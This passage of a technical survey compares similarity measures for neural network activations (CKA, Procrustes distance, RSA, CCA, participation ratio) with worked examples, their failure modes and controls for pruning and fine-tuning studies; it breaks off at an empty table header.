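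After the deletion, a linear map can still predict Y from X perfectly, because the map can delete the second coordinate too. But predicting X from Y leaves 20% of X unexplained, because Y no longer contains that coordinate. A researcher looking for lost information therefore has to fit in both directions.

Flexible maps also need testing on inputs that weren't used to fit them. A linear map for a layer of 768 units has 589,824 free parameters. With only 290 inputs, it can reproduce any Y exactly if the rows of X are linearly independent, so an exact fit to those inputs is not evidence that X and Y are related.

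Cheng and Kriegeskorte avoided this by fitting their maps on some inputs and testing them on others. They gave three language models and three vision-language models the same texts or images under two different instructions, for example to say whether a picture contains people and to say how many. They fitted maps from the activations under one instruction to the activations under the other in five steps: a shift, a rotation with uniform scaling, a separate scale factor for each rotated axis, any linear map, and a small neural network.

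The shift and the rotation with uniform scaling explained much of the change. Feeding the output of these maps back into the model also moved its answers towards those for the second instruction. But Cheng and Kriegeskorte had to allow any linear map before the fit nearly reproduced the arrangement of inputs needed for the second instruction, and this improved the answers further. Maps that preserve geometry can therefore explain much of a change but still miss the part that rearranges inputs for the task.

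Their second step fits rotation and uniform scaling together, which suits a study of prompting. A study of shrinkage should fit the scale factor alone first, as in the table. Otherwise, there is no way to tell whether rotation or scaling reduced the residual.

### Linear CKA

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is probably the best-known similarity score for neural networks. Kornblith and colleagues proposed it as a way of comparing networks without matching their units. For matrices with centred columns, its linear version is

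CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

CKA equals the cosine between XXᵀ and YYᵀ, the tables of dot products between the activations for every pair of inputs. It is therefore closely related to the scalar fit, but it compares these tables instead of the activations themselves. Rotating the activations leaves their dot products unchanged, so it doesn't affect the score.

CKA is 1 for uniform scaling, 0.970 for deletion and 0.997 for class-axis shrinkage. Deletion scores so high because CKA squares the variances. The two axes have sums of squares of 16 and 4, so the second holds 20% of the variance, but after squaring, these become 256 and 16, and the second counts for only 6%. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) reports the same insensitivity to low-variance directions in a trained language model.

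*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that CKA can also be interpreted as the agreement between linear readouts from X and Y. Each readout is the best linear estimate of a random property of the inputs, with a penalty on large weights. The agreement between the two readouts, averaged over random properties and normalised, is exactly CKA. A low-variance direction needs large weights to influence a readout, so the penalty makes the readouts rely on high-variance directions.

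A CKA near 1 means that, for a typical property, linear readouts with small weights from the two representations would agree. CKA averages over all properties equally, whereas a network's task usually depends on a few of them.

### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance is what remains between two matrices after the best possible rotation. It has a closed form:

d² = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 ‖XᵀY‖∗

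The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) notes that the distance in this form depends on overall scale. With the four inputs, the distance is 0.47 for uniform scaling, 0.54 for class-axis shrinkage and 2.00 for deletion. The first two values are close, although of the two, only class-axis shrinkage changed the geometry.

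Centring both matrices and dividing each by its norm removes the problem:

d² = 2 − 2 ‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

The distances become 0 for uniform scaling, 0.460 for deletion and 0.060 for class-axis shrinkage, on a scale from 0 to √2. Billa reports d, while Ding and colleagues report d², which turns 0.460 into 0.211. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) also defines an angular version, the arccosine of the fraction in the formula, which gives 0°, 26.6° and 3.4°. Its distances, unlike CKA, are guaranteed to obey the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both close to a third can't be far from each other.

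Harvey and colleagues prove that a small Procrustes distance between suitably normalised activations implies similar linear readouts on average. Similar average readouts do not imply a small Procrustes distance, because small differences in many directions can add up to a large distance while hardly changing the average readout.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, came from neuroscience, where Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced it in 2008. The researcher lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in X, makes the same list for Y, and correlates the two lists:

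RSA(X, Y) = correlation of the distances in X with the distances in Y

The researcher chooses both the distance and the correlation, and these choices determine what the RSA score can detect. With Euclidean distances, the score is unaffected by rotation, mean shift and uniform scaling. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) points out that many studies use Spearman's correlation, which replaces the distances with their ranks, so the score depends only on their order.

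The original four inputs are 2 apart within a class and 4 or 4.47 apart between classes. After class-axis shrinkage, these distances are 2, 3.46 and 4. Their order is the same, so rank-based RSA is exactly 1. Shrinking the first axis to 0.51 of its length would raise the within-class to between-class ratio from 0.25 to 0.96 and lower CKA to 0.87, but rank-based RSA would still be 1.

Deletion makes all the between-class distances equal, and these ties lower rank-based RSA to 0.866. Pearson's correlation, which uses the distances themselves, is 0.984 for deletion and 0.997 for class-axis shrinkage.

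Kriegeskorte and colleagues measured the dissimilarity of two inputs by correlating their activations across units. Klabunde and colleagues list this version of RSA as unaffected by scaling and mean shifts, but the claim about shifts holds only if every unit shifts by the same amount. For example, the activations (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) have a correlation of −1, and adding (10, 0, 0) to both raises it to 0.98. This version is also sensitive to rotation. If a paper reports "RSA" without naming the distance and the correlation, readers can't tell which changes the score would have missed.

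### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, looks for a weighted sum of the columns of X and a weighted sum of the columns of Y that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for further pairs, each uncorrelated with those before it. The correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on are usually combined into an average:

mean CCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ) / p

Mean CCA averages the canonical correlations between two sets of activations, though some studies average their squares. CCA compares weighted sums of units, and the weights can undo any mixing of units. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so mean CCA is unchanged by any invertible linear map. It is therefore 1 for both uniform scaling and class-axis shrinkage. Deleting one of two units isn't invertible, and it gives 0.5 if the silent unit counts as a correlation of zero, or 1 if the software drops that unit first.

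Harvey and colleagues show that the version with squares also measures the average agreement of linear readouts. The penalty applies to the variance of the readout's output instead of the size of its weights, so a direction along which activations vary little counts as much as one along which they vary a lot.

Several variants give large directions more influence:

- SVCCA discards the smallest principal components (the directions with least variance) before running CCA, and usually keeps enough of them for 99% of the variance. In the four-point example, it would drop the first axis once that axis had shrunk to about a twentieth of its length.
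- Projection-weighted CCA, or PWCCA, weights each correlation by how much it accounts for in X.
- Linear regression gives the fraction of X that a linear map from Y can predict, which is 1 for uniform scaling, 0.8 for deletion and 1 for class-axis shrinkage.

Williams and colleagues connect CCA to Procrustes distance through partial whitening, which brings the variances of different directions closer to equal before rotation. The parameter α controls the amount of whitening, from none at α = 1, which gives the angular Procrustes distance, to full whitening at α = 0, which gives a measure based on CCA. At intermediate values, uniform shrinkage alone can produce a non-zero distance because it changes the balance between the whitened and unwhitened parts. Anyone using these values to study shrinkage should therefore scale both matrices to the same norm first.

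### Participation ratio

The participation ratio describes one matrix at a time. Like the effective rank in the reinforcement learning experiments, it is a soft count of the directions in which activations vary. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, then

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The result ranges from 1, when all the variance is in one direction, to the rank of the matrix, when all directions with nonzero variance have equal variance. In the example, it starts at 20² / (16² + 4²) = 1.47. Uniform scaling doesn't change it, deletion lowers it to 1, and class-axis shrinkage raises it to 1.60.

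The participation ratio rises here only because the axis that separates the classes has become less dominant, so the increase does not show that the representation is richer.

The estimate also depends on how much data went into it. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive an approximation for P inputs and Q units:

1 / (measured PR) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1 / (true PR)

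The approximation for the measured participation ratio assumes centred data, rows and columns of similar norm, many inputs and units, and a large true ratio. Under these assumptions, a layer with a true ratio of 100 would have a measured ratio of about 68 with 290 inputs and 768 units. If an intervention doubled the true ratio to 200, the measured ratio would rise only to about 103. Removing half the units would lower the measured ratio from 68 to 62 even if the true ratio stayed at 100, so pruning studies could mistake this bias for a real change. Chun and colleagues trace the bias to terms in the formula where the same input or unit appears twice, and correct it by leaving those terms out.

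Two matrices can have the same participation ratio and vary in entirely different directions. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (2023) therefore adds a second measure, the effective number of shared dimensions, which equals CKA multiplied by the geometric mean of the two participation ratios. The paper proposes that if fine-tuning keeps a subset of the old features, the participation ratio should fall and the number of shared dimensions should roughly equal the new participation ratio. In the study's fine-tuned networks, the number of shared dimensions was close to the new participation ratio.

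The rule is exact when the original directions all have equal variance. In the four-point example, deletion keeps a strict subset of the original directions, but their variances are unequal, and the shared number is 1.18 while the participation ratio is 1.

### The measures side by side

Some properties in the first table come from Kornblith and colleagues and from Klabunde and colleagues, while the others follow from the formulas. "Yes" means the change does not affect the measure.

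| Measure | Uniform scaling | Mean shift | Rotation | Invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar fit, unexplained fraction of Y | yes | no | no | no |
| Procrustes distance, centred only | no | yes | yes | no |
| Procrustes distance, centred and scaled | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | no |
| RSA with Euclidean distances | yes | yes | yes | no |
| RSA with correlation across units | yes | only if equal in every unit | no | no |
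| Mean CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | yes | only if it keeps the same components |
| PWCCA | yes | yes | no | no |
| Linear regression of X on Y | yes | yes | yes | only for maps of Y |
| Participation ratio | yes | yes | yes | no |

The second table gives the results for the four inputs.

| Measure | Before | Uniform scaling | Deletion | Class-axis shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
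| Squared norm | 20 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Scalar fit, unexplained fraction of Y | – | 0 | 0.200 | 0.004 |
| Linear CKA with X | – | 1 | 0.970 | 0.997 |
| Procrustes distance from X, centred and scaled | – | 0 | 0.460 | 0.060 |
| Rank-based RSA with X | – | 1 | 0.866 | 1 |
| Mean CCA with X | – | 1 | 0.5 or 1 | 1 |
| Participation ratio | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1 | 1.60 |
| Within-class / between-class variance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.33 |

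Three different changes can produce the same fall in the norm: a change in size, the loss of a direction the task doesn't use, and the shrinkage of the direction it does use, the class axis. Scores that respond to all changes of geometry change more when the unused direction is deleted, but only shrinking the class axis makes the classes less distinct. That shrinkage lowers CKA by just 0.003, a difference few researchers would comment on.

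The classes are still perfectly separable after class-axis shrinkage, so a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) would score 100%. But the shrinkage reduces the margin between the classes relative to the spread within each class.

No choice of similarity score would fix the ranking, because none of the scores uses the class labels. If the second axis had separated the classes instead, deleting it would have destroyed the distinction completely, and shrinking the first axis would have improved the ratio of within-class to between-class variation from 4 to 3, but every similarity score in the table would be the same.

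### When a measure is unaffected by too much

A measure that is unaffected by more kinds of change gives fewer false alarms, but it also gives a perfect score to more pairs of representations that differ in important ways.

Mean CCA is unaffected even by shrinkage along a single axis. If an intervention shrinks the first axis to a hundredth of its length, the four inputs move to (±0.02, ±1) and mean CCA is still 1, while CKA falls to 0.24 and normalised Procrustes distance rises to 1.03. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 enters after this layer, a later unit that reads the class from the sign of the first axis would make almost no errors before the intervention and be wrong 42% of the time after it.

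Even without noise, the next layer would need new weights to undo the shrinkage. Further training would produce them slowly because gradient descent learns first along the directions with the largest variance, as Kornblith and colleagues note for linear models.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) raises a related objection, that batch normalisation is itself an invertible linear map and changes how a network behaves. The REFLOW repair of pruned networks illustrates this. Re-estimating one layer's BatchNorm statistics multiplies each unit by a constant and adds another constant. Mean CCA between that layer's outputs before and after the step is therefore exactly 1, provided no unit is completely silent. Yet a series of such steps recovered much of the accuracy that MobileNet had lost to pruning.

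Neither CKA nor Procrustes distance detects rotation, so neither can show whether a rotation of the activations changed the network's function. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) reports a numerical check in which the outputs agreed to about 14 decimal places when the weights that read the rotated activations compensated for the rotation. Without that compensation, the function changed. CKA between the original and rotated activations is 1 in both cases. In a transformer, the normalisation between the residual stream and these weights can interfere with the compensation.

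The problem also affects tools that researchers attach to a network. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares five small transformers that differed in their random seeds. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions, was trained on the first network and then applied to the other four. At every internal site, it did worse than predicting the average activation. After a single rotation of each network's activations onto those of the first, the same autoencoder explained between 97.6% and 99.0% of the variance.

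The five networks thus had nearly the same geometry, and their CKA would have been high. A sparse autoencoder or probe trained before an intervention can fail in the same way if the intervention rotates the activations. The scalar fit is sensitive to rotation, so it can detect this problem when CKA is close to 1.

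## Where similarity scores mislead

A similarity score can mislead even a researcher who knows which changes it ignores. In practice, a few extreme inputs or a few units with very large activations can account for most of the score, and a layer often has more units than the researcher has inputs. Researchers also need a baseline for the score, because a CKA of 0.95 may reflect heavy damage in one network and none in another.

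### Extreme inputs and CKA

CKA compares dot products between inputs and squares them, so inputs far from the average count for much more than the rest. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far this can lower the score. They leave a fraction ρ of the inputs in place, at most half, and add the same vector to the activations of all the others. As that vector grows longer, CKA between the original and altered activations approaches

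ρ / (1 − ρ) × ‖m‖² / s × √PR

Here m is the average activation of the inputs left in place, s is the average squared norm of all the original activations, and PR is their participation ratio, all after centring.

CKA ignores mean shifts, so moving one input away from the rest has the same effect as moving the rest away from it, and the formula also covers a single outlier. In the four-input example, moving the input at (2, 1) far away lowers CKA to 1/3 × 5/5 × √1.47 = 0.40. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 100 and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the mean, CKA approaches about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 inputs haven't moved relative to one another.

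Davari and colleagues tested the similarity score CKA on a nine-layer image classifier for CIFAR-10. They took its activations for 10,000 training images at the last layer before the output and found planes that separate the classes with about 91% accuracy. They then moved the activations for one class away from the rest, in a direction that crossed none of the planes. CKA fell almost to 0, but a linear classifier sorted over 90% of the images correctly both before and after the move. Moving the activations for a single image also lowered CKA drastically, though only at large distances.

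Moving a class is a real change in the representation's geometry, so CKA should change too. But the size of the change in CKA depends heavily on how far the class moved and not at all on whether the classes remain separable.

The same researchers retrained the classifier to keep its outputs while pushing the CKA between its layers towards chosen values. Accuracy was 85.9% before retraining, 85.5% after they pushed every pair of layers towards high CKA, and 85.4% after they pushed every pair towards low CKA. In the high-CKA network, training moved a group of images from one class away from all the others, although the objective didn't specify how to reach the target. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar result in language models. Training against CKA made the models' activations dissimilar, but the gradients of their next-token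 loss stayed as similar as before and their outputs barely differed.

Nobody manipulates CKA in an ordinary pruning study, and Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes may not arise in many applications. But outliers do arise, and the paper cites Nguyen and colleagues (2022), who traced the high CKA among the later layers of very large networks to a few dominant inputs with similar characteristics.

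Noise can also lower CKA when the structure is intact. Suppose Y contains a rotated copy of X together with strong noise in many other directions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives that CKA is then at most roughly √(k/n), where k is the number of dimensions that X occupies and n is the number of inputs. For 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, the ceiling is about 0.1.

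Small changes have the opposite problem. If E is the difference between the two centred matrices, a bound in *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) amounts to

1 − CKA ≤ about 2 √PR × (‖E‖ / ‖X‖)²

In a layer with a participation ratio of 16, a change with 5% of the norm of X can lower CKA by only about 0.02, even if it removes a distinction the task depends on.

A researcher can check for outliers by listing the norms of the rows of X and Y and recomputing CKA without the most extreme inputs. A useful second measure is neighbour overlap, which counts how many of each input's nearest few inputs in X are also among its nearest few in Y. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that stretching all distances without changing their order can change CKA but not neighbour overlap. Like rank-based RSA, neighbour overlap can therefore miss a large loss of separation between classes.

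### Very large units and cosine similarity

Many studies of language models use cosine similarity, the dot product of two activation vectors divided by the product of their norms. Some compare the activations for two inputs in one network, and others compare the activations for one input before and after an intervention. In both cases, a single unit with a huge activation can determine the score.

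In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each unit contributes to cosine similarity in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, four language models with 768 units per layer. They used 500,000 random pairs of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Wikipedia text. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, one unit contributed more than 99% of the average similarity. In XLNet's last layer, the largest unit had an average activation of 180, while the others averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

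With these figures, cosine similarity can miss a large change. The large unit contributes about 180² = 32,400 to the squared norm, and the other 767 units together contribute about 455. If an intervention replaced the activations of all 767 with unrelated values of the same size, the cosine between the original and modified vectors would still be about 0.99.

A unit that is large but constant would only push every cosine towards 1. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the large units and recomputed the cosines to see whether those units also determined which pairs looked similar. The table gives the share of the variation in the original cosines that the new ones explain. It includes GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, for comparison.

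| Model and layer | Largest unit removed | Three largest removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 3% | 2% |
| GloVe | 99% | 95% |

Timkey and van Schijndel set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. The units that dominated cosine similarity did not have a similarly dominant effect on the predictions, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer. These units mostly tracked a token's position and punctuation.

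Their remedy is to standardise each unit by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosine similarity then agreed better with human judgments of word similarity. In a study of shrinkage, the researcher should standardise both X and Y with the means and standard deviations of X. Standardising Y with its own statistics would give every unit the same variance and erase any shrinkage that differed between units.

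### Few inputs and many units

CKA is biased upwards when a layer has many units and the researcher has few inputs. For two unrelated random matrices with n inputs and p and q units, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation that simplifies to

CKA ≈ √( p / (p + n + 1) × q / (q + n + 1) )

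The ideal value is 0. The table shows what the formula gives for a layer of 768 units.

| Inputs | 768 units in both matrices | 768 units before, 384 after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 290 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

So with 290 inputs, a CKA of 0.8 is barely above the level for unrelated matrices. The last column shows that removing half the units is enough to lower this baseline, which is a further problem for pruning studies. The bias is smaller in real layers whose activations vary in few directions.

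The bias comes from the diagonals of the two tables of dot products, which hold each input's product with itself. These entries are always positive, and with many units they become much larger than the others, so even unrelated tables agree along the diagonal. The debiased estimator sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts the centring to match. If K and L are the two tables with zero diagonals, it replaces each product in the CKA formula with

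H(K, L) = [ ⟨K, L⟩ + ΣK ΣL / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 k·l / (n − 2) ] / (n (n − 3))

debiased CKA = H(K, L) / √( H(K, K) H(L, L) )

ΣK is the sum of all entries of K, k is the list of its row sums, and ΣL and l are the same for L. The result averages zero for unrelated data and can be negative. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses an estimator of this kind to compute CKA in small batches, which avoids holding a whole dataset's activations in memory.

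Murphy and colleagues used standard and debiased CKA to compare image classifiers with brain recordings of people who viewed the same pictures. They also shuffled the recordings, pairing each picture's activations with the response to a different picture. Shuffling hardly changed standard CKA for brain scans and did not change it for magnetic recordings. Debiased CKA was about zero for the shuffled data and slightly positive for correctly paired scans. For magnetic recordings, it showed no alignment even with the correct pairing. Shuffling is also a quick control for interventions. If the score stays nearly as high after the rows of Y are shuffled, it hardly depends on which input produced which activation.

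Debiasing removes the upward bias but not the random error from having few inputs. In a comparison of image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA became stable with 10,000 images, while a version that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000.

### When the mean shift carries the content

CKA and the usual form of Procrustes distance do not change when the mean activation shifts, but after some kinds of fine-tuning, that shift reveals much of what the network learned.

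In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 language models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as risky financial advice or documents containing false facts about baking. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations. They converted these average differences into related words and also used them for steering. Depending on the model, between 20% and 80% of the top words were relevant to the fine-tuning material, and steering produced text that resembled that material.

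To measure how informative the differences were, the researchers gave these results to GPT-5, let it send five prompts to both models, and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. GPT-5 identified the broad purpose for 91% of the models. Without the activation results, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

A further test showed that the models used the shift. Minder and colleagues replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the original model's component. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning material in all three models tested. It improved predictions on ordinary text in the Qwen and Llama models, which suggests overfitting. It slightly worsened them in the Gemma model, but replacing components along other directions did about as much harm.

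Minder and colleagues don't report CKA, but computing it at one token position would remove exactly the average difference they interpreted, because CKA centres each model's activations. A fine-tune that only added this vector would have a CKA of 1 with the original model. Fine-tuning probably also moves some inputs' activations relative to others, and CKA could detect that change.

The remedy is to report the mean shift alongside any centred score. The average squared change splits into two parts:

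‖Y − X‖² / n = ‖μ_Y − μ_X‖² + variance of the rows of Y − X

Uniform shrinkage, which scales every activation by c, also shifts the mean by −(1 − c)μ_X. This shift points straight towards the origin, so any part of the observed mean shift at right angles to μ_X can't come from uniform shrinkage.

Large readable shifts may occur only with narrow fine-tuning. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. Adding unrelated text to the fine-tuning data weakened the shift considerably, even at one unrelated sample for every ten. With equal amounts of both, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. In a small Llama model, the mixing also made training on the false facts less effective.

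### Testing the scores themselves

These examples show that scores can fail, but not how often. Ding and colleagues therefore proposed testing whether a score responds to changes that alter what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignores those that don't (specificity). For each network in a collection, they computed its distance from the best-performing network and the gap in performance between the two. They then checked whether distance and performance gap ranked the networks in the same order. The table gives the rank correlations for BERT models, where 1 is perfect agreement.

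| What varied | Measure of performance | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed and layer | sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Random seed and number of deleted components | sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | antonym test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
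| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | number test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance narrowly came first on the antonym test and in no other row, but it was close to the leader in most of the others. All three scores did well when the networks differed greatly, for example between layers or after many components were deleted. None of the scores was much use on the last two tests. Ding and colleagues suggest that the networks' performance may have varied too little there, or that two sources of random variation were too hard to account for at once.

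*ReSi* (2024), a later benchmark of similarity measures, distinguishes two ways to establish ground truth for testing a measure. The first, which Ding and colleagues used, compares the measure's scores with differences in the networks' behaviour. The second builds groups of networks that are alike within a group and different between groups, then checks whether the scores can separate them. The second method doesn't require interpreting a score's absolute value.

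*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) tested CKA on networks with a damaged layer, which the researchers had either reset to its initial weights or filled with new random ones. CKA could distinguish the two kinds of damage, but it predicted the network's remaining accuracy less well than either the disagreement between activations or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions.

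### Seed-to-seed variation as a noise floor

Two networks trained on the same data from different random starts usually perform about equally well, but their activations differ. The distance between their corresponding layers gives a noise floor that a claimed change should exceed. To estimate it, a researcher trains several networks, computes the similarity score for the same layer in every pair, and reports the spread. Kornblith and colleagues, for example, averaged CKA over the 45 pairs among ten networks. The pairs share networks, so they contain less information than 45 independent comparisons would.

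Ding and colleagues used this floor to show how much damage a similarity score can miss. They deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, smallest first, until its distance from the intact layer exceeded the distance between seeds. They also trained probes to classify sentences by sentiment, which scored 80% on the intact layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Measure | Components deleted when the change exceeds the floor | Probe accuracy at that point |
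|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

A change above the floor is therefore large, but a change below it may still do serious harm. Interventions are especially unlikely to exceed the floor, because a pruned or fine-tuned network starts from the original network's weights and tends to stay closer to the original than an independently trained network would.

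A high floor can also make a measure useless for some comparisons. PWCCA gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models that differed only in their seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA could distinguish the seventh layer from the fourth and the tenth despite the variation between seeds.

When an intervention involves chance, repeating it gives a second and usually tighter floor. For example, a researcher can fine-tune the same network several times, with the data in a different order each time, and compare the resulting copies. A difference between two training objectives should be larger than the differences among copies trained on the same objective.

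Some variation between seeds, however, reflects real differences in behavior. A hundred BERT models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed performed similarly on ordinary test data, but their accuracy on sentences with misleading word overlap ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The correlations of about 0.5 in the earlier table show that the scores captured part of this difference, even though the researchers computed them from ordinary sentences.

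### Small hidden changes, large output changes

A similarity score for a hidden layer can also mislead because later steps may magnify a small change. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traces the effects of pruning through the last stages of a language model. A matrix converts the final hidden activations into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

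The effects of pruning varied greatly between tasks. He et al. removed either eight attention layers or eight feed-forward layers from two versions of the Mistral model, one for retrieving documents and one for the other tasks. The table gives average scores.

| Task | Full model | 8 attention layers removed | 8 feed-forward layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
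| Document retrieval | 58.9 | 53.4 | 56.8 |
| Generating text | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |

To find out why, they removed one layer at a time from a Qwen model and measured cosine similarity at all three stages. The hidden activations and logits stayed very similar to the originals, except when the first or last layers were involved, but the probabilities often changed a great deal. For a small change Δ to an activation vector h, they derive

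1 − cos(h, h + Δ) ≈ ‖Δ⊥‖² / (2 ‖h‖²)

where Δ⊥ is the part of the change at right angles to h. Pure shrinkage has no such part, so cosine similarity can't detect it. Even a sideways change of 10% lowers the cosine by only 0.005.

The change in the probabilities follows a different rule. By the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, it is approximately

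KL ≈ variance of the logit changes / (2T²)

The variance gives more weight to tokens that were already likely. T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. The formula does not include the norm of the logits, so a change that is small relative to the logits can still have a large effect.

Suppose three tokens have logits of 20, 19 and 10, and pruning changes them to 19, 20 and 10. The cosine similarity of the logits is 0.999, but at a temperature of 1, the probability of the first token falls from 73% to 27% and the second becomes the most likely. The cosine similarity of the probabilities is only 0.65. Shrinkage can also change the probabilities. Halving the original logits lowers the first token's probability to 62%, although the cosine similarity of the logits is exactly 1.

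Multiple-choice tests are less sensitive than generation because they compare only a few answer tokens at a single step. He et al. found that pruning often preserved the relative order of these tokens. In generation, each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one different choice can alter everything that follows.

The softmax explanation is incomplete because the high hidden similarities were measured with only one layer removed, whereas the models that failed had lost eight. When He and colleagues removed eight attention layers from Qwen, similarity was much lower after the first generated token at all three stages. Small hidden changes may start the failure, but the hidden activations don't stay close to the originals once the texts diverge. A study of a pruned language model therefore needs to compare output probabilities and generated text as well as hidden activations.

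### What the scores still rank reliably

These failures mostly concern the absolute value of a score, while the case for using the scores rests on comparisons between layers or conditions. According to *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, linear CKA reliably matches corresponding layers of networks trained from different initializations, where several other measures fail. Klabunde and colleagues cite evidence that CKA and Procrustes distance follow differences in behaviour more closely than CCA does.

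The scores can also track damage from pruning. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) pruned individual layers of a transformer by removing their smallest weights. CKA stayed high throughout the network until 40% of a layer's weights were gone, and task performance held up too. Beyond that point, CKA fell by different amounts in different layers.

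Davari and colleagues advise using CKA with other measures, such as Procrustes distance, rather than abandoning it, and relating each result to the kind of similarity that the measure captures. A ranking is most credible when every condition has the same inputs and number of units, the differences exceed the noise floor, and debiased CKA and Procrustes distance give the same order. If the two orders differ, the cause may be a few extreme inputs, which affect CKA more, or many small changes in low-variance directions, which affect Procrustes distance more.

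## Controls that hold the size of the intervention fixed

A similarity score describes how far an intervention moved the activations, but it doesn't show whether that distance alone caused the effect. Large changes tend to disrupt a network whatever they target. A size-matched control tests for this by making another change of the same norm with a different direction or target. If the effect comes only from the size of the change, the control should reproduce it. If the control has little effect, the direction or target matters.

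The result of a size-matched control depends on where the researcher measures size. Two weight updates with the same norm can change the activations by very different amounts, and changes of equal size to the same activation can leave it with different norms.

### Equal weight updates in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually changes the later layers of a network more than the earlier ones. The later layers are closer to the output, where the training signal enters, so they may simply receive larger updates. Billa tested this explanation with 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 language models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters.

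For each run, Billa passed 290 inputs through the network before and after fine-tuning and averaged each input's activations over its tokens. He then computed the centred and scaled Procrustes distance at seven depths, from 10% of the way through the network to the last layer, and fitted a straight line to the distances. A slope of 0.3 means the fitted distance rises by 0.3 from the input end to the output end.

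The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs that used standard training methods and −0.03 in the other. The pattern held in transformers, a state-space model and a recurrent network, and linear CKA gave slopes of the same sign. Slopes tended to be steeper when the new training objective differed more from the original one.

The fitted slope can be positive even if the distance rises only at the last layer. For example, if the distance is 0 at the first six depths and 0.5 at the seventh, the slope is about 0.32. In GPT-2, the last layer accounted for 98% of the change in CKA summed over the seven depths, compared with 41% in BERT-base.

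Billa's control, called equal-step, rescales each layer's update after every training step:

new W = old W + τ (‖W‖ / ‖ΔW‖) ΔW

Here W is all the weights of one layer, ΔW is the update the optimiser proposed, and τ is 0.001. Each layer's update keeps its direction but is rescaled to exactly 0.1% of the norm of that layer's weights. If larger updates to later layers fully explained the slope, it should disappear.

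The table shows the slope under standard training, then under equal-step. A sequential block passes the attention layer's output to the feed-forward layer, while a parallel block gives both layers the same input and adds their outputs. SimCSE and Barlow Twins are contrastive objectives, which train a network to produce matching activations for two altered versions of the same text.

| Model | Blocks | Predicting tokens | Predicting spans | SimCSE | Barlow Twins |
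|---|---|---|---|---|---|
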